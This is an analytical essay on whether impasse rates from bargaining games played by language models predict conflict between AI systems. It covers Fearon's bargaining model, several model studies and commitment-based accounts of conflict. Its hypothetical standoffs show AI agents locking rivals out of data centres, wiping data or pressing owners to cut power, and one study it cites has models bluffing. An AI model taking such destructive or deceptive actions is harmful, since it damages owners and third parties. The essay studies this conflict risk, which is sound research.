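# What laboratory impasse rates say about high-stakes conflict between AI systems

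## Demand games, standoffs and the bargaining model of war

Bargaining failure occurs when two sides don't reach an agreement that both had reason to make. Examples include a strike that costs workers and the firm more than the disputed wage, and a lawsuit that uses up the sum at issue. Economists and psychologists have long studied such failures with small games played for money. Researchers now give the same games to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and count how often two of them fail to agree. That count is a much less reliable guide than it appears to how AI systems would behave in a dispute over something of real value.

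In a typical trial, two language models receive the rules of a game as text, and each must claim a share of 100 tokens without seeing the other's claim. If one claims 60 and the other 50, the total exceeds 100 and neither gets anything. The only loss is in a recorded score, and the experimenter starts the next trial.

In a standoff, AI systems control real resources, and each can harm the other if they reach no agreement. For example, two systems that work for rival companies might dispute control of a data centre, where each can lock the other out of some of the machines, wipe stored data or persuade its owner to cut the power. Or two systems that manage drones for opposing forces might both have orders to hold the same airfield.

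Both standoffs are invented, though some of their elements exist. Groups of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) are still fairly rare, but Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, report that such groups already trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to commanders in battle. Hammond and colleagues call it "conflict" when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and "miscoordination" when agents fail to cooperate despite having the same goal. Two systems can come into conflict in this sense even if each does exactly what its owner wants, because the owners may want different things.

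The hope of learning about disputes over data centres from laboratory disputes over tokens rests on the idea that the two have the same structure. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) says that problems of cooperation, from driving on a motorway to arms control, "share fundamental commonalities". That seems right, but cooperation can fail at very different rates in problems that have the same structure.

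### The rules of three games

Three games recur in this field. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on representative versions of all three, along with 35 other games.

In the **demand game**, two players each claim a share of a fixed sum at the same time. If the claims fit within the sum, each player gets what it claimed. If they exceed it, both get the disagreement payoff, which is usually zero. Affonso uses a sum of 100 tokens. The game is named after the mathematician John Nash, whose *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950) modelled negotiation as a non-cooperative game, meaning one in which each player chooses alone and no outside party holds them to a deal. Any two claims that add up to exactly 100 are stable, because neither player could gain by changing its own claim. For example, the best reply to a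 claim of 70 is 30, and the best reply to 50 is 50. The rules therefore don't single out one division. Each player has to guess what the other will claim, and a wrong guess either pushes the total above 100, in which case both get nothing, or leaves tokens unclaimed.

In the **ultimatum game**, one player, the proposer, offers a split of the 100 tokens, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. Each player gets the proposed share if the responder accepts, and both get nothing otherwise. A responder who cared only about tokens would take any offer above zero, and a proposer who knew this would offer a single token. But Affonso puts typical human offers at 40 to 50 per cent, and human responders do reject offers they consider unfair, even though they then get nothing.

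**Alternating offers** comes closest to haggling. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) analyses a version in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1 until one accepts the other's proposal. They have a reason to settle because delay leaves them worse off. Rubinstein proved, for instance, that if each player loses a fixed amount for every period of bargaining and the first proposer loses less, the only division consistent with rational play at every stage gives the first proposer the entire pie. Affonso's version lasts five rounds, and the pie shrinks with delay.

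An **impasse** is a bargaining episode that ends without agreement although some agreement would have left both sides better off. In the demand game, this happens when the claims add up to more than 100. Claims of 40 and 40 waste 20 tokens but still count as an agreement. In the ultimatum game, every rejection is an impasse, even the rejection of an offer of zero, because the proposer could have offered a split that gave both players more than zero. In alternating offers, a rejection before the last round is only a delay, while a rejection in the last round is an impasse. If the pie shrank by a tenth each round, players who settled in round three would divide 81 tokens instead of 100, but they would still have reached an agreement.

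The **impasse rate** is the share of episodes in an experiment that end without agreement, and it depends heavily on the rules of the game. Two players who make simultaneous claims have one chance to reach a compatible split, whereas players who exchange offers over five rounds have five chances and learn something about the other side's position from each refusal. An impasse rate of ten per cent in one game is therefore not the same finding as ten per cent in another. Most of Affonso's games also run for ten rounds against the same opponent, with the full history in view, so a player who overclaims in round two may be trying to secure a better share later.

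### When refusing is right

Some negotiations should fail. If a seller will take no less than $200 for a bicycle and the buyer will pay no more than $180, both are right to walk away. A side's **outside option** is what it gets, or can take by force, if there is no agreement. When no agreement would leave both sides better off than their outside options, ending without one is a **warranted refusal**. If the buyer would instead pay up to $230, any price between $200 and $230 would suit both, so failing to agree would be an impasse.

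Research on human negotiators sometimes defines impasse more broadly. In *Negotiation Impasses*, Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2022) count any negotiation that one or both parties break off, whether or not a deal would have served them, and then sort the cases by who wanted the breakdown. They asked people about their most recent negotiation that ended without agreement. Both sides wanted that outcome in 17 per cent of cases, one side forced it on the other in 39 per cent, and neither side wanted it in 44 per cent. The exact figures deserve little weight because they rely on people's own reports of what both sides intended. Still, they suggest that a raw count of failed negotiations combines breakdowns that one or both sides chose with breakdowns that neither wanted.

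Schweinsberg and colleagues also raise a problem with the narrower definition. A negotiator may turn down a profitable deal to look tough to the next customer, which is an impasse when that deal is considered alone but may be profitable over the whole series of deals. The definition still works if the outside option includes everything the negotiator gains by refusing, including reputation. But then an observer who sees only that deal cannot always tell which kind of failure it was.

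This problem does not arise in a single round of the three games, because the disagreement payoff is zero and any split that gives both sides something beats disagreement. Every failure to agree is therefore an impasse, which experimenters like because they can count failures without having to judge them. But the games then don't test whether a player knows when to refuse a deal, which matters a great deal in a standoff. People sometimes accept deals worse than their alternatives, which negotiation researchers call agreement bias. A language model that accepted every offer would have an impasse rate of zero, but if it were put in charge of a data centre, it would accept disastrous deals too.

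### Fearon's model

To tell an impasse from a warranted refusal in a standoff, one has to know what each side could get by fighting. The usual tool is the bargaining model of war, which political scientists built for disputes between states. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the best-known statement of the model, whose core needs only arithmetic.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. A wins with probability 0.6, and fighting costs each side 10 whoever wins. On average, fighting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. So A should accept any share of 50 or more, and B any share of 30 or more, which leaves A at most 70. Any division that gives A more than 50 and less than 70 is better for both than fighting. The set of divisions that both sides prefer to their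 outside options (here, fighting) is the **settlement range**, which Fearon calls the bargaining range.

The general version is hardly longer. Let the prize have size 1, let *p* be A's chance of winning, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the costs of fighting. A prefers a share *x* to a fight when

*x* > *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>.

B gets the remainder, 1 − *x*, and prefers that to a fight when 1 − *x* > 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>, which rearranges to

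*x* < *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

The range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, so its width is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, the total cost of the fight. Relative strength determines where the range lies but not how wide it is. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.8, the range moves to 70–90 but is still 20 wide. If A's chance stays at 0.6 and the fight costs each side 20 instead of 10, the range widens to 40–80. Fearon measures costs relative to the value of the prize, so two sides that care little about the prize have high costs in this sense even if a fight would do little damage.

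As long as fighting destroys any value, then, there is some division that both sides prefer to it. In the example, both know in advance that a fight would destroy 20 of the 100. Fighting is worth 50 to one side and 30 to the other, so both expect to gain from it, but a 60–40 split gives each of them ten more. The expected gain therefore doesn't explain why they would fight, although Fearon found that scholars often treated it as explanation enough. An explanation of war between rational opponents has to show why they did not find such a split, or could not agree on it.

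The result depends on three assumptions that deserve a second look when the parties are machines. The first is that there is a true probability of victory, and that the sides' estimates of it don't differ so much that they hide the range. The second is that both sides can divide the prize finely. The third is that neither side prefers an all-or-nothing gamble to a sure share of the same average value. Fearon thinks this last assumption is safe for most political leaders, and compares the exception to a compulsive gambler. Whether it holds for an AI system depends on what its developers trained it to pursue. If A's objective is to control the whole data centre, and it places no value on having only part of it, A will settle only for 100. B will refuse because fighting is worth 30 to it, so the range disappears even though the building is as divisible as before. Nobody knows how common such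 objectives would be in deployed systems.

Fearon's own answers to the puzzle are private information, commitment problems and indivisible prizes. **Private information** is what one side knows about its strength, costs or aims and the other does not. It can prevent a deal because each side has a reason to bluff about it. A **commitment problem** arises when an agreement that would leave both sides better off fails because one side will later have reason to break it, as when one side is growing stronger. With an **indivisible prize**, there may be so few possible outcomes that none falls within the range.

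Fearon has much less faith in indivisibility than in the other two explanations, and his abstract counts "essentially just two mechanisms". Most disputes involve several issues, and one side can offer the other money to settle. The sides can also take turns or draw lots. Fearon mentions Mafia dons who apparently shared out construction contracts by lottery to avoid a war between families. Where a prize does resist division, as with two candidates for one throne, he suspects that domestic politics is usually the obstacle. His argument applies fairly well to a data centre, where two systems could divide the machines or the hours, but less easily to an airfield that one army needs in order to deny it to the other.

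Several writers have since applied the same causes to AI. The AI Safety Book's chapter *Conflict* names power shifts, information problems and indivisibility as factors that could lead AI agents to fight instead of negotiating. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model at length to conflict between AI and humanity. He expects information failures to be especially likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure, and commitment problems because those capabilities may grow in jumps. Both reasons seem to apply at least as strongly when both sides are AI systems. His third cause is a lack of focal points, the shared landmarks such as borders and cities that let human enemies agree on limits to a war. This cause may matter less between two AI systems, since they could have more in common with each other than either has with a state.

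In this model, a demand game is a standoff in which fighting is worth nothing to either side, so the settlement range runs from 0 to 100. In the numerical example, fighting is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, which leaves only 20 to gain by bargaining. Suppose the two make simultaneous demands, A for 65 and B for 40. Each side would do better accepting the other's demand than fighting, but the demands add up to 105, so there is no agreement and the 20 is lost.

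### From a laboratory rate to a standoff

**External validity** is the degree to which a finding from one setting holds for other agents, settings, treatments or outcomes. A difference in any one of the four can keep a laboratory finding from holding in a real standoff. The agents in the standoff may be later models than those in the experiment, or the same models with tools and standing instructions from an owner. The setting is a live dispute rather than a page of rules. The treatment (whatever the experimenter varied) may be a poor substitute for the real thing, as when a larger number of tokens represents higher stakes. The outcome in the laboratory is a score of zero, while the standoff may end in destroyed equipment or deaths.

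Work on human negotiation gives some idea of how large the gap can be. Schweinsberg and colleagues searched the text of more than 175 negotiation exercises used by teachers and experimenters, and found 3,055 hits for words that indicate agreement against 232 for words that indicate impasse. In one popular exercise, the parties share $18 million if they reach a deal; if they do not, the seller loses six months and the buyer loses $12.5 million. By their account, the range of acceptable deals is 72 to 100 per cent in well-known exercises, against around 5 per cent in car purchases. On eBay, 55 per cent of 25 million negotiations ended without a deal. That figure surely includes many warranted refusals, so the comparison does not prove that exercises understate the rate of true impasses, but it does show that designers can unintentionally build a push towards agreement into a bargaining task.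 The token games are an extreme case, because their range of acceptable deals is as wide as possible and players gain nothing by refusing.

For language models, the corresponding comparison has hardly begun. Affonso planned variants with cover stories and different goals but did not run them at scale, and lists transfer to natural-language dealings with real economic stakes as something still to test. Hammond and colleagues ask for studies of how well tests and simulations match real deployments. In the meantime, someone might want to draw at least three different conclusions from a laboratory rate, and these need very different amounts of support.

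The boldest claim is a **probability of conflict**: if two models reach an impasse in 12 per cent of trials, about 12 per cent of standoffs between them will end in a fight. This holds only if everything that affects the rate is the same in the laboratory and in real standoffs, or its effect is known well enough to correct for. Even a perfect theory might not explain much about a single standoff. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that what remains is partly chance, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If he is right, a rate is at least the right kind of thing to look for, but estimating it would require observing many real standoffs rather than laboratory trials.

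A **ranking of models** is a more modest goal than a forecast of their failure rates. Suppose, hypothetically, that model X fails in 10 per cent of laboratory games and model Y in 20. If their rates in standoffs turned out to be 1 and 2 per cent, or 40 and 60, the laboratory rates would be useless as forecasts but would still correctly identify X as the safer choice. The ranking would be wrong if the new setting affected the models differently enough to reverse their order, for example because X gives way easily over tokens but refuses to give up its owner's property. There are signs that rankings can change even between one laboratory game and another. Affonso measured how often models cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other although both do better if neither does. The models that cooperated most did not, on the whole, demand less when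 bargaining. However, the same paper reports that Anthropic's models, which cooperated a lot, claimed smaller shares in the demand game than OpenAI's newest ones, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Rankings also go out of date. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano.

The last of the three inferences concerns the **direction in which a condition pushes the rate**. An experimenter changes one thing, such as the cost of failing to agree, sees impasses become rarer or more frequent, and infers that the same change would work the same way in a standoff. Neither the level of the rate nor the order of the models has to carry over. This inference is the easiest of the three to defend, especially when the effect appears in several games and a theory explains it, but the direction can also reverse. In the numerical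 example, suppose the cost of fighting rises for B alone, from 10 to 30. B will now accept as little as 10, and the settlement range widens from 50–70 to 50–90. Having more acceptable divisions should make agreement easier. But A now has a reason to hold out for 85, and if B holds out for at least 20, they will fight even though fighting now costs B more.

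## Impasse rates measured in language models

Published failure rates for bargaining between language models range from under 1 per cent to about 70 per cent. Both extremes come from the same small model playing the same game under different instructions. Other experiments report how much models demand but not how often those demands are incompatible. Nobody has yet measured a rate that could be applied to a standoff, and the published rates depend heavily on how the experimenters set up the game and recorded the answers.

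### Average demands and impasse rates

In Affonso's ten-round demand game, Anthropic's models claimed 32 to 41 of the 100 tokens on average. Some models also bargained with copies of themselves (**self-play**) and with different models (**cross-play**). Average demands in cross-play ranged from 32 to 51 per cent of the total. The paper measures how much each player demanded and how much its demands varied within a game, but it gives no impasse rate because it does not report how often two claims added up to more than 100.

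Two players who claim the average of 41 each leave 18 tokens unclaimed, and two who claim the average of 51 each overshoot by only 2, but the impasse rate also depends on how one player's claims line up with the other's. Affonso's two measures don't capture this. Suppose two models each claim 30 tokens in half of the rounds and 60 in the other half, so that both average 45. If one always claims 60 when the other claims 30, the total is always 90 and they never reach an impasse. If each chooses at random, both claim 60 in a quarter of the rounds, and the impasse rate is 25 per cent. If they always make the same claim, the rate is 50 per cent. Each model's average and spread are the same in all three cases. Copies of the same model may be especially likely to make matching claims, since both work from nearly the same prompt.

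Near the limit, a small difference in the average claim can greatly change how often models fail. Two models that always claim 50 never fail, but raising both claims to 51 makes them fail every time. But two models that average 51 could also fail in only one round out of fifty, if both claim 100 in that round and 50 in the others.

Affonso has published every choice, so anyone could count the impasses among the 16 mostly cheaper models that played one another. To keep costs down, the nine strongest models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played only against fixed strategies (simple programs that follow a set rule), meeting each program once per game. These trials show how a model treats a particular kind of opponent, but they can't be used to count impasses between models, such as how often two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 would make incompatible demands.

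The same battery includes a commons dilemma that is close to a second demand game. Each player takes up to 50 units from a shared stock, and everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds 70. With two players, this is a demand game over 70 units with capped claims. Affonso classes it as a cooperation game and pools it with nine others, so the published averages don't show how often the total exceeded 70.

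### Failure rates in talks of several rounds

Zhou, Chen and Li (2026), in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, counted how often two copies of Gemma3-12B failed to agree when negotiating over road space. Gemma3-12B is a Google model small enough to run on a mobile workstation. One copy represented all the self-driving vehicles on a road and the other all the human-driven ones. In each round, the first agent announced a claim between 0 and 1 with a message, and then the second did the same. If the claims added up to 1 or less, the talks ended and each side received its claim. Otherwise they continued, for up to five rounds. Of 1,080 talks, 330 (30.6 per cent) ended without agreement.

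Zhou and colleagues used four sets of instructions, each in 270 talks, and the results differed enormously:

| Instructions | Talks without agreement | Impasse rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides: get as much road as possible | 187 | 69.3% |
| Only the human-driven side: be fair | 101 | 37.4% |
| Only the self-driving side: be fair | 41 | 15.2% |
| Both sides: be fair | 1 | 0.4% |

(The number of failures in the third row is the total of 330 minus those in the other three rows.) A few sentences in the prompt thus took the same model from almost always reaching agreement to failing in more than two-thirds of talks. The overall failure rate of 30.6 per cent mainly reflects the decision to run the four settings equally often.

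The gap between the two middle rows is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the effect of a fair objective depends on which side has it. But the two aggressive sides also had different prompts. The self-driving side was told to take as much road as possible "even if this harms" the other side, while the human-driven side's instructions mentioned only reducing the other's share. The harsher wording coincided with the higher failure rate, so it may explain some of the gap. Removing background facts about traffic also cut the failure rate from 45.2 to 29.6 per cent when only the human-driven side had a fair objective.

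Extra rounds hardly helped the agents settle. The agents took 4,958 turns in all. The 330 failed talks ran for the full five rounds and account for 3,300 of those turns. That leaves 1,658 turns for the 750 agreements, or about 1.1 rounds each, so at most 79 agreements came after the first round. Some agents moved further apart. In one failed negotiation, the combined claims rose from 1.05 in the first round to 1.42 in the last.

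This also weakens one of the study's comparisons. In all 330 failed talks, at least one agent raised its claim after the other had criticised its position or pressed it to concede, compared with 2.7 per cent of successful talks. But an agent cannot raise its claim before the second round, and few successful talks got that far. Zhou and colleagues warn that longer talks offer more opportunities for escalation.

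The penalty for failing to agree was also fairly small. After five rounds without agreement, each side received road space in proportion to its share of the traffic, and every payoff shrank by a tenth for each round of delay. The fallback was therefore worth about 66 per cent of what the same split would have been worth in the first round. The failed talks still count as impasses, because both sides would have done better by agreeing to that split early. By the fifth round, though, the payoffs from an agreement would have shrunk as much as the fallback, so neither side could do better than the fallback unless the other did worse. In a demand game where both sides get nothing if they fail to agree, both have a reason to give way until the end, and the same model might well fail less often.

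*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found much lower failure rates in cases adapted from business-school negotiation courses. Thirteen models exchanged free-form messages for up to six rounds about matters such as a salary or a licence fee. Each side had private information and an outside option. In cross-play, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal ranged from 3.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 21.1 per cent for ERNIE-4.5.

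These rates probably understate how often language models in general would fail to close deals, because models that regularly failed were unlikely to pass the study's screening. Zhu and colleagues started with 326 candidates and kept those that could refuse when no acceptable deal existed and could complete a valid deal in a test case where one did.

Low deal rates in this study seem to reflect poor bargaining more than stubbornness. ERNIE-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash closed the fewest deals, but they were also among the models most likely to accept a deal worse than their outside option. A stubborn negotiator would also miss good deals, but it wouldn't accept bad ones. Poor bargaining may become less common as models improve, but stubbornness might not, especially if owners ask for it.

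### Changes of wording, opponent and version

If an impasse rate is a stable property of a model, it should stay about the same when the prompt is reworded but the game is unchanged. Zhou and colleagues changed the agents' goals, so a large effect is to be expected. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, kept the payoffs fixed and varied only how the prompt described them. In their bluffing game, each player holds a number from 1 to 6, announces a number at least as high, and decides which of the other player's announcements to challenge. Under the original wording, GPT-4o Mini bluffed in 8 per cent of the rounds in which it held 3 or less. Under two drier descriptions of the same game, it bluffed in 65 to 67 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at about 59 per cent throughout.

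Haiku bluffed far more than GPT-4o Mini in the original version and slightly less in the reworded ones. Each model played only ten games per version, and Pechon-Elkins and Chun note that the new prompts also displayed the permitted range of announcements more prominently. Bluffing is also different from overclaiming, but it would be surprising if wording affected bluffs this much and demands not at all. A ranking of models by impasse rate could therefore also change with the wording.

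Other features of a game can have an equally large effect on the same model. GPT-5 Mini cooperated only 6.3 per cent of the time in Affonso's cooperation games. It was also one of seven models in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the overall cooperation rate was 89 to 95 per cent after they removed empty answers. For the overall rate to be that high, GPT-5 Mini must have cooperated more often than it did in Affonso's games. The rules may explain the difference. Pechon-Elkins and Chun let players exchange messages before each choice and didn't tell them when the game would end. Affonso's players could not exchange messages, and they knew the number of rounds. Knowing when the game will end gives a player reason to betray in the last rounds, when the other player has little chance to retaliate.

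Impasse rates also depend on the opponent. In *PieArena*, GPT-5 reached a deal in 96.1 per cent of its negotiations with other models. Against business students, 11 of 144 negotiations failed (7.6 per cent), about twice the failure rate against models. The cases were different and the number of failures is small, so the comparison is only suggestive. A model that rarely fails to reach a deal with accommodating opponents may still fail often against a copy of itself.

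Results also change from one version to the next. Affonso tracked cooperation across generations but did not publish a comparable series for demands. Google's cooperation rate rose from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash, while the rate for OpenAI's small models fell. Even neighbouring versions differ. GPT-5.3 cooperated 23 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 48 per cent, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 36 per cent. These four models met each opponent only once per game, so the estimates are rough, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals within each pair do not overlap. A standoff two years from now would involve models that nobody has tested yet, and the direction of past changes gives little guidance about how they would behave.

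Affonso found that the most cooperative models did not demand less, which seems to count against the idea that falling cooperation will make impasses more common. But the finding rests on demands made in cross-play, which included none of the models that cooperated at around 70 per cent. The most cooperative model in cross-play was Gemini 3 Flash, at 56.8 per cent. The evidence therefore suggests only that differences in cooperation among the 16 mostly cheaper models did not lead to clear differences in demands. Nobody has shown whether they lead to differences in impasse rates.

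Studies also disagree about how hard models bargain. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, in *LLM Rationalis?*, report that four leading models tended to anchor at the extremes of the range of possible agreements, whatever their bargaining power. Affonso's models mostly claimed less than half. Different rules might explain the difference, because an extreme opening offer does little harm when there is time to make concessions, but an extreme demand in a simultaneous game can leave both players with nothing. Shah and colleagues also found that more capable models did not negotiate better, whereas in *PieArena* GPT-5 clearly outperformed weaker models.

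### Recording errors

All these figures are valid only if the recorded choices are the ones the models made. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that this was often false in their own data. After publishing results from 1,855 games in March 2026, they checked them against the raw answers and withdrew several of their main findings. They had limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (chunks of text), and some models used up the limit on hidden reasoning before giving an answer. The software then recorded a fixed action as the model's choice.

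In the prisoner's dilemma, the software recorded a betrayal whenever a model returned no move. Kimi K2, a reasoning model from the company Moonshot, returned nothing in 78 per cent of its rounds, and the first version of the paper described its betrayals as strategic and well timed. In an auction, the software filled in the theoretically correct bid for 89 per cent of Kimi K2's turns, so the model looked like an expert bidder even though it had rarely answered. In the bluffing game, substituted moves made up 29.7 per cent of all recorded moves.

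None of these was a demand game, but the same fault could create or hide impasses in one. Suppose the true impasse rate between two models is 20 per cent, and one side's answer comes back empty in 30 per cent of rounds, regardless of how the round would have gone. If the software records an empty answer as a claim of 1 token, nearly all of those rounds count as agreements, and the measured rate falls to 14 per cent. If it records a claim of 100, the measured rate rises to 44 per cent.

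Discarding the affected rounds would give the right impasse rate in this example, but only because the empty answers were unrelated to the outcome. A model may well deliberate longest, and so run out of space most often, when its opponent has just made an aggressive demand. The discarded rounds would then be the ones most likely to end in impasse, so the measured rate would be too low.

In a repeated game, the error also affects the other player. A model whose opponent appears to claim 1 token every time will learn to claim 99 and look greedy in the record. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found a similar effect in the bluffing game, where wins against opponents that were not really answering inflated the other models' ratings by 43 to 176 points.

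Affonso guarded against this problem better, with limits of 4,096 tokens for standard models and 16,384 for reasoning models. Affonso excluded answers that the software could not read and reports that they made up under 1 per cent. However, the paper reports 54,560 trials from the cross-play design, while its counts for the 16 models add up to 47,969. An impasse rate calculated from the public data could be inaccurate if the missing trials are disproportionately ones in which a model struggled to answer.

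Formatting errors can also inflate impasse rates. Zhu and colleagues score a negotiation as a failure if the final terms do not pass an automatic check. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced valid output only 68 and 62 per cent of the time, and the invalid output often consisted of correct terms with comments added. No model's deal rate was below 78.9 per cent, so at least some of the invalid output apparently still counted as a deal. Any that did not would have been recorded as a failed negotiation even though the parties had agreed.

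Missing data can also produce a false rate of zero. The first version of Pechon-Elkins and Chun's paper reported that the drier prompts eliminated bluffing, because the analysis looked for the moves in a field that the records for those prompts did not contain and counted the missing data as zero. A program that counted impasses this way would report that every negotiation ended in agreement.

A wrong theoretical benchmark can lead to the wrong conclusion even when the data are correct. Pechon-Elkins and Chun originally reported that bluffing by players who held 3 or less converged on the equilibrium rate, which they put at 34 per cent. They had calculated that rate from payoffs that did not match the game's. They later recalculated the equilibrium from the real payoffs and found that players who hold 1 or 2 always bluff and players who hold 3 never do, so the correct rate is two thirds.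 The apparent convergence came largely from empty answers that the software had recorded as a claim of 1, which is never a bluff. Among real answers, the rate was between 48 and 64 per cent.

Affonso's supplement seems to contain a similar mistake in a close relative of the demand game. Two players each request between 11 and 20 dollars. Both get what they asked for if the requests total 20 or less; otherwise only the lower request pays out, and ties split. The first case can never occur, because two requests of at least 11 total at least 22. The supplement gives 15 each as the equilibrium, although a player who expected the other to ask for 15 would do better by asking for 14. The same mistake in a demand game would not change the number of impasses, but it could change how people interpret them. For example, if theory correctly applied predicts impasses 20 per cent of the time, a reader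 who was told it predicts none could mistake rational risk-taking for a malfunction.

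## Incompatible demands and binding commitments

Better software and larger samples could fix most of these faults. Even a perfectly measured impasse rate would come from a game over tokens, but it would still matter because a demand game nearly isolates a real cause of conflict. Each side commits to a demand while unsure what the other will demand, and the two demands turn out to be incompatible.

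None of Fearon's causes is present in the game. Both players know the rules and the payoffs, so neither has private information about its strength or costs. The split takes effect at once, so nobody can break the deal later, and 100 tokens can be divided finely enough to allow a compromise. Players still reach an impasse, and this can happen without either making a mistake.

### A rational risk of impasse

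Take a single round over 100 tokens, and a player who expects the other side to demand 40, 50 or 60 with probabilities 0.15, 0.70 and 0.15. Its own options then look like this:

| Own demand | Chance that the demands fit | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 40 |
| 50 | 85% | 42.5 |
| 60 | 15% | 9 |

A demand of 40 always succeeds, but a demand of 50 pays more on average, although it fails whenever the other side demands 60. A player who wants as many tokens as possible on average therefore accepts a 15 per cent risk of getting nothing. It would accept any risk below 20 per cent, because an 80 per cent chance of 50 is worth the same as a certain 40. (The limit would be lower if failure cost something instead of paying zero.)

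The 15 per cent is one player's estimate, and the rate an experimenter records could be very different. Two players who both hold these beliefs each demand 50 and never fail. If the beliefs accurately describe a population, and the experimenter pairs its members at random, about 23 per cent of pairs overclaim. In another case, a player is 90 per cent sure that the other will demand 40, and otherwise expects 50. This player does best to demand 60, which yields 54 on average. Two players who both think this way fail every time, although each expected to fail one time in ten.

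The impasse rate depends largely on how well each side forecasts the other. An experimenter who records only the claims cannot tell a sensible gamble from a bad forecast. Asking each model beforehand to estimate how likely its opponent is to make each possible claim would help, although the model may not act on the forecast it states.

### DiGiovanni's two-phase model

This reasoning also holds when the parties are bargaining over something other than tokens. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) applies similar reasoning to advanced AI systems that dispute something of value, such as computing power or a legal settlement. DiGiovanni works at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group concerned with conflict between AI systems. The model is about **binding commitments**, which are demands or threats that a party has made itself unable to withdraw.

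Two agents, Alice and Bob, each commit to a *program*, a bargaining procedure that can take the other's program into account. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually give in. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and fights if the two disagree. The model divides their interaction at a time T, when both agents first know which program the other has committed to.

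After T, the agents report their demands and what each will do if bargaining fails. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource. If they have locked in incompatible demands, as when Alice wants 50 per cent and Bob wants 70, each carries out its fallback, which could mean leaving the resource alone or starting a fight.

Before T, the agents decide how they will bargain. Alice might commit never to accept less than half, or hand her remaining decisions to a successor built to follow a certain rule. She might also wait and think. She can open or close the channels through which she would learn what Bob has committed to. Closing a channel can help her, because Bob gains from committing early to a high demand only if he expects the news to influence her. If he knows that it can't reach her, he has less reason to commit. Unfortunately, Bob can close his channel for the same reason,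 and then both of them choose without knowing what the other has committed to.

Two players in a demand game can make incompatible demands even if they don't choose at the same instant, as long as each demand becomes final before the other side can see it. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example in which two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource, and each needs some time to verify what the other has done. Both lock in 60 per cent before either finds out, so the demands add up to 120 per cent.

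Like the demand game, the model also assumes away private information. It treats every commitment as fully credible and leaves out reputation and the choices of human developers. DiGiovanni says none of these simplifications is trivial. But the model does not assume that the agents will reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is the best reply to what the other does. Demands of 50 and 70 are not an equilibrium, because Bob would do better to demand 50. Standard bargaining theory often sets such outcomes aside, but a blind commitment can easily produce them.

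### Why capable systems might still fight

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) argue in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that even very capable AI systems might not find a way around these problems. They start from Fearon's causes and accept that advanced systems could overcome much of the difficulty. Two systems might let copies of themselves inspect each other to reveal what each is willing to do, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. But these remedies could come too late, since systems able to start a destructive conflict may exist before systems able to design a trustworthy successor. A system racing its rivals may also be unwilling to spend time making itself transparent.

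Incompatible commitments are a separate cause of conflict. Clifton and colleagues call this miscoordination, though Hammond and colleagues use that word only for agents that share a goal. Even a system that can prove anything about itself and bind itself perfectly may have to commit before it knows what the other side has committed to. Better commitment technology could make incompatible commitments more frequent, because a system that cannot bind itself can always back down.

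They draw a comparison with Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who thinks the other is likely enough to swerve should go straight, and if both drivers reason this way, they crash. Affonso's battery also includes Chicken, so counting the crashes there would give a second measure of the same cause.

Reading the other side's code doesn't remove the problem either. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows this with a small example in which two AI assistants must agree on one of three slots for a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to the first assistant's owner and 1 to the second assistant's owner, the second slot is the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get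 0. Each owner submits a program that can read the other program's code before it picks a slot.

One available program asks for its owner's favourite slot but gives way to any program that always insists on its own. If each owner thinks the other will probably submit this flexible program, the best reply is a program that always insists. Insisting pays 3 if the other side gives way, while giving way pays 1, so insisting is better once its chance of success exceeds one in three. Both owners therefore submit programs that always insist, and no meeting takes place. The programs could read each other perfectly, but each owner had to choose a program without seeing the other's choice.

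If this is right, it is the best argument for taking laboratory impasse rates seriously. Private information and broken promises may become smaller problems as AI systems improve, while the cause that the demand game isolates could remain. But Clifton and colleagues show only that capable agents can fail in this way. They do not estimate how often this would happen, which depends on what real systems would believe about one another.

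### Conflict that is costly only to people

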